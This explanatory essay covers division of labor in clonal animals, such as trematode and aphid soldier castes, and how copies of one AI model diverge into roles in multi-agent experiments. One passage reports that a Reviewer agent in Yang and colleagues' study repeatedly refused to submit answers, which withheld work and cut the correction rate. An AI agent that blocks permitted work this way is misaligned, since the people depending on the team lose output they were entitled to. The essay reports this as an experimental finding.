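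They found no strong evidence of a sterile caste in any of them. In about 70 percent of the infections, embryos were visible or probably visible in the smallest rediae, and they were clearly missing in none. Some colonies had two peaks in body size, but none had the wide gap typical of marine species.

There is much less evidence on behavior. The researchers dissected most of the snails in fresh water before they realized this made the rediae sluggish, so they had usable attack tests from only two infections. In those they saw three attacks, two by large rediae and one by a small one. The study makes a good case that small rediae in these species can breed, but not a good case that they don't fight.

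The researchers also unexpectedly found that, in eight infections from three species, some of the large rediae had unusually large pharynges. At least some of these rediae contained developing cercariae, so they might be less specialized soldiers that still breed. A big, aggressive redia probably harms the snail more than a small one does, but that matters less if the snail will soon die anyway. Nobody has yet tested whether these rediae defend the colony.

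*Haplorchis pumilio* has a fully sterile soldier caste in a freshwater snail. It belongs to the Heterophyidae, one of the three families in which researchers had already found soldiers in marine snails. None of the Vermont colonies seems to belong to any of these families, so ancestry may explain part of the apparent difference between marine and freshwater trematodes. Researchers would need to compare related species in short-lived and long-lived snails to separate the effect of ancestry from that of host lifespan.

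Researchers have looked for soldiers in only about 40 species, counting those in Vermont, or about 0.2 percent of the 20,000 trematode species that Yong says exist. Many of the 40 came from a few snail species in California, Japan and New Zealand. Researchers have also missed soldiers in species they had already described, because a small redia without embryos looks like a young one. For example, researchers had reported two types of redia in an earlier study of one New Zealand species of *Parorchis*, and many of the small ones had no germinal mass, but the researchers did not consider that the small ones might be soldiers.

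## How many specialists a clone should make, and when it should make none

Most animal clones probably have no soldiers, even allowing for some that biologists have overlooked. This is puzzling, because under Hamilton's rule selection should favor any help among exact clones that adds more offspring than the helper gives up. In *The Evolution of Soldiers in Aphids*, Stern and Foster (1996) considered the whole clone instead of the individual aphid. A clone puts some of its young into defense and the rest into reproduction, just as a body puts some of its food into muscle and some into eggs or sperm.

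Relatedness hardly matters in this view, because another aphid is either a member of the clone or an outsider whose offspring don't spread the clone's genes. A nymph that becomes a soldier also has no genetic conflict with its mother. The best number of soldiers therefore depends on how much reproduction the clone loses by producing them and how much protection it gains.

A colony grows more slowly when its defenders are sterile or die fighting, and also when they grow thicker skin and larger legs or take longer to mature. In *Hemipodaphis persimilis*, for example, all the youngest nymphs defend the gall. If nymphs stay in that first stage longer, the clone has more defenders but waits longer for breeding adults.

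### The Stern and Foster model

Stern and Foster assumed that selection favors the clone that grows fastest. In their model, a clone's growth rate *g* is

*g* = *b*(1 − *c*) − *d*₀ − *d*(1 − *q*)

where *b* is the birth rate, *c* is the share of reproduction the clone gives up to have soldiers, *d*₀ is the death rate from causes other than predators, *d* is the death rate from predators when there are no soldiers, and *q* is the fraction of those predator deaths that soldiers prevent. Soldiers pay if *dq* is greater than *bc*, which means that they save more aphids than the clone fails to produce. With a birth rate of 10 and a predation rate of 5, a clone that gives up a tenth of its births loses 1 per unit of time, so its soldiers must prevent more than a fifth of the predator deaths.

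To find the best investment, Stern and Foster needed a link between *c* and *q*. They chose *q* = *yc*^*x*, with *x* between 0 and 1, so that each addition to the force protects less than the one before. Setting the slope of *g* to zero gives a best investment of

*c* = (*xyd*/*b*)^(1/(1 − *x*))

A smaller *x* means more effective soldiers. When *y* is 1, an investment of 10 percent prevents half of the predator deaths if *x* is 0.3 but only 13 percent of them if *x* is 0.9. The next table shows the best investment for both kinds of soldier when the predation rate is 5.

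| Birth rate | Best investment, effective soldiers (*x* = 0.3) | Best investment, weak soldiers (*x* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 14% | 6% |
| 5 | 18% | 35% |

A clone should invest more in soldiers when its birth rate is lower or predation is higher. Having better soldiers doesn't always mean it should make more of them. A clone with effective soldiers should nearly always keep a few, while a clone with weak ones should have practically none until its birth rate falls close to the predation rate, and then it should produce many.

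The model assumes unlimited food, exponential growth and a constant risk of predation, and it leaves out the ants that guard many aphid colonies. Stern and Foster acknowledge that these assumptions fit only part of the life cycle. Many gall colonies have a fixed end date, and the risk from predators often changes with the density of their prey. This changing risk is a serious problem for the model because soldier investment varied with colony size in every species researchers had checked.

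Field evidence for the predictions was thin. As summer went on, *H. persimilis* adults carried fewer mature embryos and their nymphs stayed longer in the defending stage, which fits the prediction about birth rate. But predation may have changed over the summer too, and nymphs born late had little chance of breeding anyway. If the share of soldiers in the bamboo aphid *Pseudoregma bambucicola* followed predator outbreaks at all, it seemed to rise just after them.

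A clone benefits less from making soldiers when it shares its colony with other clones. If a colony contains *N* clones of equal size, a clone that makes soldiers bears the whole loss in reproduction but receives only 1/*N* of the protection, so its soldiers must prevent *N* times as many deaths to make up for that loss. A clone without soldiers can meanwhile benefit from its neighbors' soldiers. In two *Pemphigus* species with no known soldiers, as many as a quarter of the aphids in a gall differed genetically from its founder, which fits the model. But the sumac aphid *Melaphis rhois* has no known soldiers either, and only one of 690 galls contained two genotypes, so a lack of outsiders is evidently not enough for a species to have soldiers.

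### A worked example in which the best number is zero

In Stern and Foster's formula, protection rises so steeply from zero that the best investment is never exactly zero. In a colony of a few hundred aphids, 0.03 percent amounts to none, but a different curve shows more clearly why a clone might do best without soldiers. This example is an illustration with invented numbers. If *p* is the share of soldiers and *S*(*p*) is the colony's chance of survival, its expected output is

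*W* = (1 − *p*)*S*(*p*)

The first soldiers increase output only if *S*′(0) > *S*(0), where *S*′(0) is how steeply survival rises as the first soldiers appear. A colony that will probably survive anyway has more to lose by giving up breeders, and less danger for soldiers to remove. Suppose that

*S*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *s*₀)*e*^(−5*p*)

where *s*₀ is the chance of survival without soldiers. Each additional percentage point of soldiers then removes about 5 percent of the remaining risk.

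| Share of soldiers | Survival, dangerous site | Output, dangerous site | Survival, safe site | Output, safe site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 51% | 0.46 | 94% | 0.85 |
| 26% | 78% | 0.58 | 97% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 93% | 0.47 | 99% | 0.50 |

At the dangerous site, *S*′(0) is 4 and *S*(0) is 0.2, so the first soldiers are well worth making, and the best share of soldiers is about 26 percent. At the safe site, *S*′(0) is 0.5 and *S*(0) is 0.9, so the clone does best with no soldiers, even though they are equally good at both sites. The best share falls to 19 percent when survival without soldiers is 50 percent, to 3 percent when it is 80 percent, and to zero when it is above 83 percent.

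At the dangerous site, any share of specialists between 20 and 33 percent gives an output within 3 percent of the maximum. Selection among clones in that range would be weak, so the wide variation in measured caste ratios doesn't necessarily mean that many clones are doing badly.

### Why so few aphids have soldiers

Nearly all aphids reproduce clonally for most of their life cycle, yet by 2002 biologists had found soldiers in only about 60 of some 4,400 species. All of these belong to two closely related groups, in which roughly one species in eight has soldiers. Soldiers are rare even though Stern and Foster estimated that they had evolved at least six to nine times. Simpson (2012), in *The evolutionary history of division of labour*, points out that many colonial and social animals also have no division of labor after as much as 500 million years of evolution.

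Clonality removes the genetic obstacle to soldiers, but it doesn't make *S*′(0) greater than *S*(0). An aphid clone on an open leaf may do better by breeding fast and sending out winged young before predators destroy it. Biologists have proposed several conditions that could make defense worthwhile, including a defensible home, a long stay in it, and effective weapons.

The evidence is strongest for the defensible home. A few soldiers can guard a gall with a small entrance, and its walls help keep out other clones. In the worked example, this would replace the 5 in the exponent with a larger number. Soldiers are known to have evolved only in lineages that form galls. However, many gall-forming aphids have no soldiers, and some *Pseudoregma* soldiers live in open colonies on bamboo. Those soldiers probably evolved separately from the ones in galls, since they are at an earlier stage of growth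 and fight with horns on their heads rather than with their mouthparts. A gall therefore makes soldiers more likely, but they can also evolve in a generation that lives without one.

A long stay matters because small risks accumulate. If predators destroy 10 percent of undefended colonies each month, 90 percent survive for one month but only 53 percent for six. With the curve from the worked example, the best share of soldiers rises from zero for a one-month stay to about 18 percent for a six-month stay. Taborsky's *The evolution of division of labour* also lists lasting membership as a condition for division of labor in general. In *Pemphigus*, the first species in which biologists found soldiers all had long-lived galls, but biologists later found that the young of four species with shorter-lived galls also attack predators. The most aggressive soldiers belong to *P. spyrothecae*, which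 has an especially long gall phase, so a long stay may favor more specialized defense without being necessary for defense to evolve.

Weapons explain the pattern less convincingly, since every aphid has piercing mouthparts. The habit of using them on other animals may be rarer. In both groups with soldiers, some founding females fight over the places where galls can form. Founders of *Epipemphigus niisimae* stab each other, often to death, and those of *P. betae* can shove and kick for two days. Stern and Foster suggest that later generations could have turned this behavior against predators. Cleaning may also have helped this defense evolve, because young aphids that push waste out of a gall meet whatever is trying to get in.

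Soldiers may be effective only in large numbers. When researchers put hoverfly larvae in small arenas with young *P. spyrothecae*, all seven larvae that faced 45 to 90 soldiers died, but fewer than half of those that faced 5 to 20 did. If a few soldiers achieve little, *S*′(0) can be too low even where a large force would bring a net benefit. Selection would then eliminate the first soldiers before a lineage could evolve many. The trials were too small to show whether survival really depends on soldier numbers in this way, but if it does, that would help to explain why many gall-forming species have no soldiers.

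Comparing predation on species with and without soldiers won't easily settle the matter. Once soldiers evolve, predators may evolve ways around them, so a species' losses today can be very different from its ancestors' losses when soldiers first appeared.

### When specialists do better than generalists

A clone can have defenders without having specialists. In some aphids, for example, ordinary nymphs attack intruders. Similarly, each clonal raider ant could do some nursing and some foraging. Specialists are better only if there is some gain from concentrating a task in fewer individuals.

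Kramer and Kümmerli (2021), in *Losing out to improve group fitness*, trace the usual explanation for division of labor to the economist Adam Smith, who argued that specialized workers become more skilled, so the same number of people produce more. Biologists call this an accelerating return, because doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the result. It can come from practice, or from a task that takes a lot of effort before it yields anything. Some algae cells, for instance, must grow to the size of a whole daughter colony before they can reproduce, so half the effort produces less than half the offspring.

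*The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* (Cooper, Frost and colleagues, 2021) describes such returns with the curve *x*^α, where *x* is the share of its effort that an individual puts into a task. Returns accelerate if α is above 1 and diminish if it is below 1. Another simple illustration is a group of two individuals with two tasks. The group's success is the total output for one task multiplied by the total output for the other, so the group fails if nobody does one of the tasks.

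| α | Both individuals split their effort evenly | One specialist for each task | Each picks a task by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 on average |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 on average |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 on average |

When α is 2, an individual that puts half its effort into a task produces only a quarter of what a specialist does. Two generalists therefore produce a total of 0.5 for each task, and multiplying the two totals gives 0.25. When α is 0.5, half the effort yields 71 percent of a specialist's output, so generalists do better.

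Effort lost in switching between tasks can change whether generalists or specialists do better. If α is 1 and switching wastes a tenth of each generalist's effort, the generalists' score falls from 1 to 0.81, and specialists do better. If α is 0.5, switching would have to waste more than half of each generalist's effort before specialists did better. A raider ant that spends a few minutes walking between the larvae and the foraging area may therefore lose too little effort for switching alone to justify specialization.

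Some tasks can't be done in the same cell at the same time. Cyanobacteria use photosynthesis to make sugar, and many also turn nitrogen from the air into a usable form, but the oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzymes that convert nitrogen. Zhang and colleagues describe two solutions. *Anabaena* grows in filaments in which 5 to 10 percent of the cells specialize in converting nitrogen and never divide again, while *Plectonema boryanum* cells alternate between the two tasks over the day. Incompatible tasks therefore don't require specialists if each cell can alternate between them. Mathematical models suggest that specialized cells can produce more, because switching takes time and materials.

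### Specialization without accelerating returns

Cooper and colleagues found that division of labor can evolve even when returns don't accelerate. This can happen, for example, when individuals differ from the start, so that each can take the task it is better placed to do. In a branching chain of cells, those with three neighbors receive more help than those with two, so they are better placed to reproduce.

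Whether specialists do better can also depend on who benefits from the help. Suppose two cells each divide one unit of effort between reproduction and making a substance both need to survive, and a cell's output is its reproductive effort times the amount of the substance it receives. If both split their effort evenly, each produces 0.5 × 0.5, for a total of 0.5. If one cell makes only the substance and passes on a share λ of it, the other can put all its effort into reproduction and produce λ. The specialists therefore do better if λ is above 0.5, even though neither is more efficient at its task. In a well-mixed group of *n* cells with linear returns, helpers must pass on more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of what they make for specialization to do better.

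This route could suit sterile soldiers, since their work benefits the clone only by protecting others. But Kramer and Kümmerli point out that nobody yet knows whether real divisions of labor have evolved without accelerating returns. To find out, researchers would have to vary how much helpers help and how much breeders breed, separately and together, and measure the whole group's success.

The members also need some way to end up in different roles. Cooper and colleagues found that if each member takes a role at random, specialization evolves only when returns accelerate. This is because, in a group of two, both individuals choose the same task half the time and the group fails. As the last column of the table shows, choosing at random is still better than having two generalists when α is 2, but not when α is 1 or less.

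The disadvantage of random choice shrinks quickly as the group grows, though. With α at 1, a group of *n* members that each choose a task by coin toss scores on average (*n* − 1)/*n* as much as a perfectly divided group. That is 50 percent for a pair, 83 percent for six and 99 percent for a hundred. A wasp clone with a thousand embryos could therefore leave much of its caste ratio to chance, while a raider ant colony of six gains more from a mechanism such as response thresholds.

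Cooper and West (2018), in *Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization*, modeled how far specialization should go once it is beneficial. They found that selection can favor extreme specialists, with some individuals depending completely on the help of others. They also found that division of labor usually, though not always, requires large efficiency gains and little conflict within the group. Clones easily meet the requirement for little conflict. Fewell and Bronstein note that when one task is much more burdensome than another, a group may share the tasks instead, and give purple-crowned fairy-wrens as a possible example. An unequal burden creates no genetic conflict among exact clones, so they have less reason to share tasks.

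### Is a colony with castes one adapted unit?

Biologists often describe an insect colony as if it were designed to maximize its success. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, worked out when natural selection justifies this description. In 2009, Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen had justified it for clonal groups, but they assumed all members were interchangeable, which excluded colonies with queens, workers or soldiers.

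Twyman and Gardner modeled colonies with one queen and a fixed number of workers that never reproduce. They used the Price equation, which expresses the change that selection causes in a gene variant's frequency as the covariance between carrying the variant and reproductive success. Suppose half the queens in a population carry a variant, and their colonies produce an average of 1.2 new colonies while the others produce 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the variant's frequency rises from 50 to 60 percent. Because only queens reproduce in this model, selection acts entirely through differences between colonies.

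The researchers then compared this process with a mathematical description of an agent that chooses whichever possible colony forms and behaviors give the colony the highest fitness, and established six links between the two. For example, if every colony already has the best possible form, no rare variant can spread. If all colonies fall equally short of that form, at least one possible variant can spread. If some colonies do better than others, selection favors the genes found in the more successful ones.

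All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's traits. But when the workers' genes help determine them, the link between colony success and genetic change is guaranteed to have an effect only if the queen and workers are related. Otherwise workers could carry genes that make the colony thrive while the queen passes on different ones. The result means that selection pushes colonies toward higher colony fitness, not that real colonies are optimal. It also assumes that colonies do not affect one another.

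For clones, being one adapted unit is separate from having permanent castes, though the word "superorganism" tends to merge the two. A clonal raider ant colony has no permanent castes, but selection has almost no genetic differences to act on within it, so the 2009 argument applies reasonably well. The colony can therefore be one adapted unit, even if Boomsma and Gawne would not call it a superorganism. An aphid or wasp clone with sterile soldiers fits neither model exactly, because it has castes but also many breeders. Those breeders share one genome, so the same reasoning should extend to them, at least while no other clone moves in.

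### Castes and cell types

Stern and Foster open their review with a remark by the biologists John Krebs and Nicholas Davies that sterile aphids are perhaps no more surprising than nose cells that make no sperm or eggs. The comparison works well for *Copidosoma*, whose soldiers have no germ cells and so can't make sperm or eggs either. It also works for the nitrogen-fixing cells of *Anabaena*, which depend on their neighbors to reproduce. The filament makes none of these cells if the water already contains usable nitrogen. Like the clone at the safe site, it does best without specialists when they would have nothing to contribute.

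Soldiers can even lack what they would need only for growth. Most *Colophina arma* aphids carry bacteria that they need to grow and reproduce, but the soldiers have none. Stern and Foster propose thinking of the bacteria as an organ that a clone can enlarge or omit depending on what each kind of aphid does. This is one of several explanations, and the bacteria's absence doesn't show which is correct.

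The comparison is weaker where members can move between groups. Body cells stay attached to one another, and a caterpillar's skin encloses a wasp clone, but an aphid can walk into another clone's gall. Clones also mix in some microbes. *Dictyostelium* amoebas live separately until food runs out, then gather into a stalk of cells that die, topped with spores that survive. When two strains gather together, Zhang and colleagues report, the strain that normally turns more of its cells into spores produces more than its share of the spores, even if it doesn't change its behavior. Its spores tend to be smaller and less likely to survive, so it doesn't necessarily end up with more survivors. But the number of helpers that is best for a strain on its own can put it at a disadvantage in a mixed group, a problem that cells in a body rarely face.

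## How copies of one AI model come to do different jobs

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, much as members of an animal clone share a genome. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds to any text. A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context, which is all the text available to it, including instructions, messages and stored notes. When developers give an instance a goal and let it act on its own, they usually call it an agent.

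### What copies share and what can differ

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) describes an agent as a model together with a role, objectives, planning methods, stored knowledge and tools. Copies share the model but can differ in any of the other parts. They can also differ by chance, or because developers have added a small trained part to some of them.

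| Source of difference | What it changes | How long the difference lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | The instructions an instance reads about its job | As long as the prompt stays in its context |
| Messages and work so far | The rest of its context | Until the context ends |
| Stored memory | Notes that an instance saves and rereads | From one session to the next |
| Tools | What an instance can find out or do | As long as it has access |
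| Random sampling | Which token it picks | One token, unless the result stays in its context |
| Adapter | A small set of trained weights added to the unchanged model | Until developers remove or retrain it |

Only an adapter changes the probabilities that an instance computes from a given text. The other sources of difference between instances change the text, the actions available or which tokens are randomly sampled.

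### Why identical copies cannot divide labor

Copies that have the same context and always pick the most probable token will write the same text, because they compute the same probabilities at each step. If they also receive the same messages, they will keep doing the same thing. An instruction such as "one of you should check the work" doesn't give them different jobs, because either every copy starts checking or none does.

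Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, used a group of identical agents as the baseline for a study of how beliefs spread. They linked 48 agents in a network, all running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same role, and asked them all the same question, such as whether terbutaline is a treatment for asthma. They read the model's belief directly from the probabilities of the tokens for "correct" and "incorrect", counting the remainder as "neither", instead of letting it pick an answer at random. All 48 agents therefore started with exactly the same belief, which is a result of the design and not an experimental finding.

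The copies could then diverge because of their places in the network. In each of ten later rounds, an agent read how many of its neighbors agreed, disagreed or were unsure. An agent with three neighbors reads a different summary from one with eight, so their contexts differ.

Randomness can also lead copies to do different jobs. Developers control it with a setting called temperature, *T*. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability *p* that it computed. At other temperatures above 0, it picks with a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), so a lower temperature favors the likeliest token more strongly. At 0, the model always picks the likeliest token. In a simplified example, ten copies each choose between writing code (*p* = 0.9) and testing it (*p* = 0.1). At a temperature of 1, an average of one copy in ten will test the code, while at 0 all ten will write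 it.

| Temperature | Chance that a given copy tests | Chance that none of the ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 88% |
| 1 | 10% | 35% |

Sampling alone doesn't give any copy a lasting role. If all ten copies chose again every hour, testing would pass from one to another. A role can last if a copy's choice stays in its context and influences its next choice. Similarly, in threshold reinforcement, doing a task makes an ant more likely to repeat it.

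Copies of a model can behave differently even at temperature 0. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran teams of the same model twice on the same mathematics problems. The prompts were identical in both runs until an evaluator graded the first answer, but that grade differed between runs on 102 of 1,598 problems because a shared server does not give exactly repeatable results.

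### Assigned roles

Developers usually assign jobs to copies through role prompts rather than waiting for their behavior to diverge. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of assigning roles by deleting them. Each team had three agents, all copies of one model. The Planner broke the problem into steps and was told not to compute or state an answer. The Executor carried out the plan, and the Reviewer criticized the result and decided whether to submit it.

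In the role-free teams, the researchers gave all three agents the same prompt, telling each that it was one of three agents solving the problem together and asking for its current best answer. The agents still took turns, read one another's messages and could see their place in the order. The researchers compared the teams on competition mathematics, using three different models in turn.

| Model | First rounds in which all three agents gave their own final answer, with roles | The same, without roles | Change in first-answer accuracy without roles |
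|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 0% | 97–98% | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 85–88% | +5.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87–90% | No clear change |

The share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 0.120 with roles to at least 0.846 without them. Without roles, the three agents mostly worked as solvers, one after another. Part of the rise comes from the role-free prompt, which asks every agent for an answer. But the result also shows that different contexts are not enough to divide labor. The Executor's replacement had read one more message than the Planner's, and the Reviewer's had read two more, yet all three usually did the same job.

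Dividing the labor did not improve the first answer, and with gpt-oss-120b that answer was better without roles. Yang and colleagues suggest that this model's solutions vary between attempts, so three separate attempts give it more chances to be right, but they did not test this. It is not very surprising that roles didn't help, since a Planner and an Executor have the same abilities when both are the same model.

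Roles did affect how often teams corrected wrong answers. An evaluator that had the correct answer checked each submission and gave the team a hint if it was wrong. Teams had up to six rounds. With gemma-4, teams with roles eventually corrected 22 percent of the problems they had failed, compared with 61 percent for teams without roles. Final accuracy was 84.6 percent with roles and 92.1 percent without.

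The Reviewer seems to have caused much of this difference by refusing to submit. On problems they first got wrong, gemma-4 teams with roles submitted 1.27 answers on average, and role-free teams submitted 3.20. In 84 of 316 such cases, the team with roles never submitted anything, so it never received a hint. The prompt forbade the Reviewer to approve an answer immediately after a failure, but that rule covered only 19 percent of its refusals. An agent instructed to criticize may keep finding flaws.

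To test this explanation, the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted the team's answer in every round, whatever the Reviewer decided. On a set of 400 problems, the share of failures that the team corrected rose from 19.8 to 61.3 percent, and the researchers detected no difference from the role-free team. This is fairly direct evidence that the Reviewer's power to withhold answers had lowered the correction rate, but it comes from one run with one model, and the evaluator knew the correct answers. A strict Reviewer could be useful where outside checks are expensive or unreliable.

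In a further comparison, the researchers ran teams without roles or the evaluator's feedback, since deleting the prompts that carried the roles also deleted the feedback. With gemma-4, these teams corrected only 5 percent of their failures, compared with 22 percent for teams with roles. Such an experiment can easily mislead, because the gap looks like a benefit of roles even though the teams also differed in whether they saw the feedback.

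Yang and colleagues also tried to enforce the division of labor by giving the Planner a message format with no space for an answer. The Planner stopped giving answers, but it could still work out the solution inside its plan. Overall accuracy did not improve, and 8 to 17 percent of these runs never finished, mostly because the agents could not produce messages in the required format.

### Job titles and instructions

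A role prompt can name a job or explain how to do it. Orogat and colleagues tested these separately with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. They asked single agents to write programs that learn to make predictions from a dataset, then ran the programs and scored the predictions. Some agents received a title, such as "Data Scientist" or "Engineer". Others received an expert procedure, or a tool that described the dataset. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a program's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

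| What the agent received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| The title "Data Scientist" | 37.3 | 34.8 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| An expert procedure without a title | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| An expert procedure and the title | 66.7 | 40.3 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| The dataset tool without a title | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |

Neither the title alone nor any of the other titles improved results. The procedure helped on all four datasets, even without a title. The tool helped on the WiFi data, where the agent needed to know more about the data, but not on Yelp or Volkert, where it needed a better method.

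These scores are good evidence against relying on job titles with this model, but the size of the other gains is less certain. The researchers ran each setup only once, and a perfect score on real Yelp ratings is suspicious. One of the dataset's 184 features may reveal the answer. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than current models, which might respond differently to a title. Still, the result fits the planning teams' results, where an explicit ban on answering accounted for most of the division of labor.

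### Roles that arise through interaction

In those experiments, the developers chose the jobs beforehand. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for roles that nobody had assigned. He had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a game in which each agent proposes a whole number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether their total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group.

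The game shows why being identical can be a difficulty. Suppose the target is 304. If all ten agents guess 30, their total is 300, which is too low. If they all then guess 31, the total is 310, which is too high. Ten identical whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can't reach 304 unless at least one agent guesses differently.

In preliminary tests with 7,150 groups, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8 percent, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50 percent. The temperature effect is consistent with the idea that randomness helps copies stop making the same guess, but the tests did not establish that this is the cause.

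The main experiment had 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the third condition, the agents received characters and were also told to think about what the other agents might do.

To detect roles, Riedl first subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess. If the target is 304, an equal share is 30.4, so a guess of 35 counts as +4.6. He then tested whether a model in which each agent has its own usual level, or its own rate of change, fits a group's guesses better than a model in which all agents behave alike apart from shifts between rounds. This is close to a direct test for division of labor.

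He also measured whether the group behaved as more than a collection of separate agents. One of his measures is

*S* = *I*(*V*(*t*); *V*(*t* + 1)) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ(*t*); *V*(*t* + 1))

where *V*(*t*) is the group's total error in round *t* and *X*ₖ(*t*) is agent *k*'s adjusted guess. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) is how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. *S* is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even after adding up what each of those guesses predicts.

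In many groups, the agents differed consistently from one another. Such groups were more common when the agents had personas, and most common when they were also instructed to think about one another. Riedl attributes the differences in the plain condition to random noise and temporary drift. The current guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably predicted the group's next error only in the condition with both personas and the instruction, which suggests that those agents were adjusting to a common goal.

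The evidence for lasting differences is stronger than the evidence from *S*. After corrections for statistical bias, *S* was typically above zero in all three conditions, and a test combining all the groups was highly significant. But only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the usual significance test, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the more differentiated groups did not clearly perform better. The instruction may have improved performance indirectly, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). The experiment did not test the instruction on agents without personas, so it cannot show whether thinking about one another is enough to create roles among plain copies or only strengthens differences that personas introduce.

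### Copies compared with different models

Many groups of AI agents contain several models, so their members can differ for reasons that don't apply to copies of one model. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, compared a mixed group with eight copies of LLaMA 3.3 70B. Each group discussed a project, such as developing a food delivery app on a budget of €50,000. The prompt gave each agent a nickname and a list of the others, but no role. Two other AI models labeled every message for behaviors such as taking the lead or agreeing.

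These labels gave each agent a behavioral profile. El Kandoussi compared the profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the behaviors in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 among the copies. The copies were much more alike but not identical, as expected at a temperature of 0.8.

Different weights do not guarantee different roles, however. When El Kandoussi left the system prompt empty, similarity in the mixed groups rose to 0.89. The comparison with copies is also imperfect, because only the mixed groups included a model that returned nothing but error messages, and the other agents sometimes reacted to these. All the copies were of one model, so copies of other models might differentiate more.

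Savcisens and colleagues also found that when all 48 agents ran the same model, giving them random roles such as "chemist" changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little effect on how far the group agreed. Replacing some of the copies with versions further trained in medicine, chemistry or other fields had a large effect on agreement. Some agents also had more influence on their neighbors than others did, and this difference lasted.

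### Memory and differences that grow over time

Most of these experiments ended after a few rounds. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) followed six agents for about twelve weeks as they wrote, made music and talked to people and one another online. Each agent stored memories and kept files describing how it should act and what kind of being it was. The underlying model retained nothing between sessions, so the agent reread these files whenever it started up, and it could rewrite them. An early interest could therefore shape what an agent did next, and that activity could add to the record of the interest.

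The researchers tested whether they could tell the agents apart by what they wrote. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. They then calculated a silhouette score,

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is a text's average distance from other texts by the same agent, and *b* is its average distance from those of the nearest other agent. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means that the agents' texts overlap.

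The agents developed different concerns, which showed in the texts they wrote when no one had messaged them. The score for these texts was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and remained well above its starting level through June. The agents sounded alike in their conversations with one another on Discord, a chat platform, where the score stayed near zero.

The six agents were not all copies of one model. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B. The difference in models probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the agents' texts were hard to tell apart at the start, when the models already differed. But agents on different models might respond differently to the same experiences and so diverge faster than copies would. The two Claude agents are a closer comparison. One mainly wrote essays and the other composed more than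 a thousand pieces of music, but one pair is only anecdotal evidence.

Even for this mixed group, the study cannot establish that memory caused the differences, because it was observational and the researchers kept changing the system. In late April, for example, they removed instructions saying that the agents were personal assistants and should not pursue goals of their own. They later added new ways for the agents to choose activities and learn from them. People also repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. In a better test, researchers would start several copies of one model with empty memories, leave the system unchanged, and later swap the copies' memory files. If the roles depend on memory, each copy should then take on the role of the copy whose file it received.

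### Roles that come from training

Training can also make copies differ in their weights. In *NeuroMAS*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) arranged agents in layers, with each layer sending messages to the next and a last agent giving the final answer. All the agents used one model whose original weights stayed fixed, but each position had its own set of trainable weights, called an adapter. In the main experiments, which used the small model Qwen3-0.6B, each adapter had about 2.3 million weights, compared with roughly 600 million in the model.

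The researchers told each agent its position and the format of its messages, but not what job to do. They then trained the whole group on questions with known answers:

1. Each agent writes its message, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. The group receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each adapter changes to make its own message more likely if the reward was higher than usual, and less likely if it was lower.

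The adapters all start with no effect on the model. They can then diverge because agents in different positions read different texts and write different messages, even though they all receive the same reward.

A group of three agents did better than a single trained agent on all six tests. For example, the group's accuracy was 56.5 percent on science questions and 30.5 percent on programming problems, while the single agent's was 46.0 and 17.7 percent. Both had the same total number of trainable weights, but the group ran the model three times per question. In a fairer comparison on algebra questions, the researchers let the single agent answer three times and took a majority vote. It reached 37 percent, only two points below the group. With seven runs, the gap was wider, with the single agent at 32 percent and the group at 42 percent.

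The three-agent group also beat MALT on all six tests. MALT is a trained system that assigns its three agents the jobs of generating, checking and refining an answer, so the lack of predefined jobs did not seem to hurt the group's performance. The evidence from larger models is limited. With a model of 7 billion weights, the group solved 5 of 33 competition problems, while the single agent solved 3.

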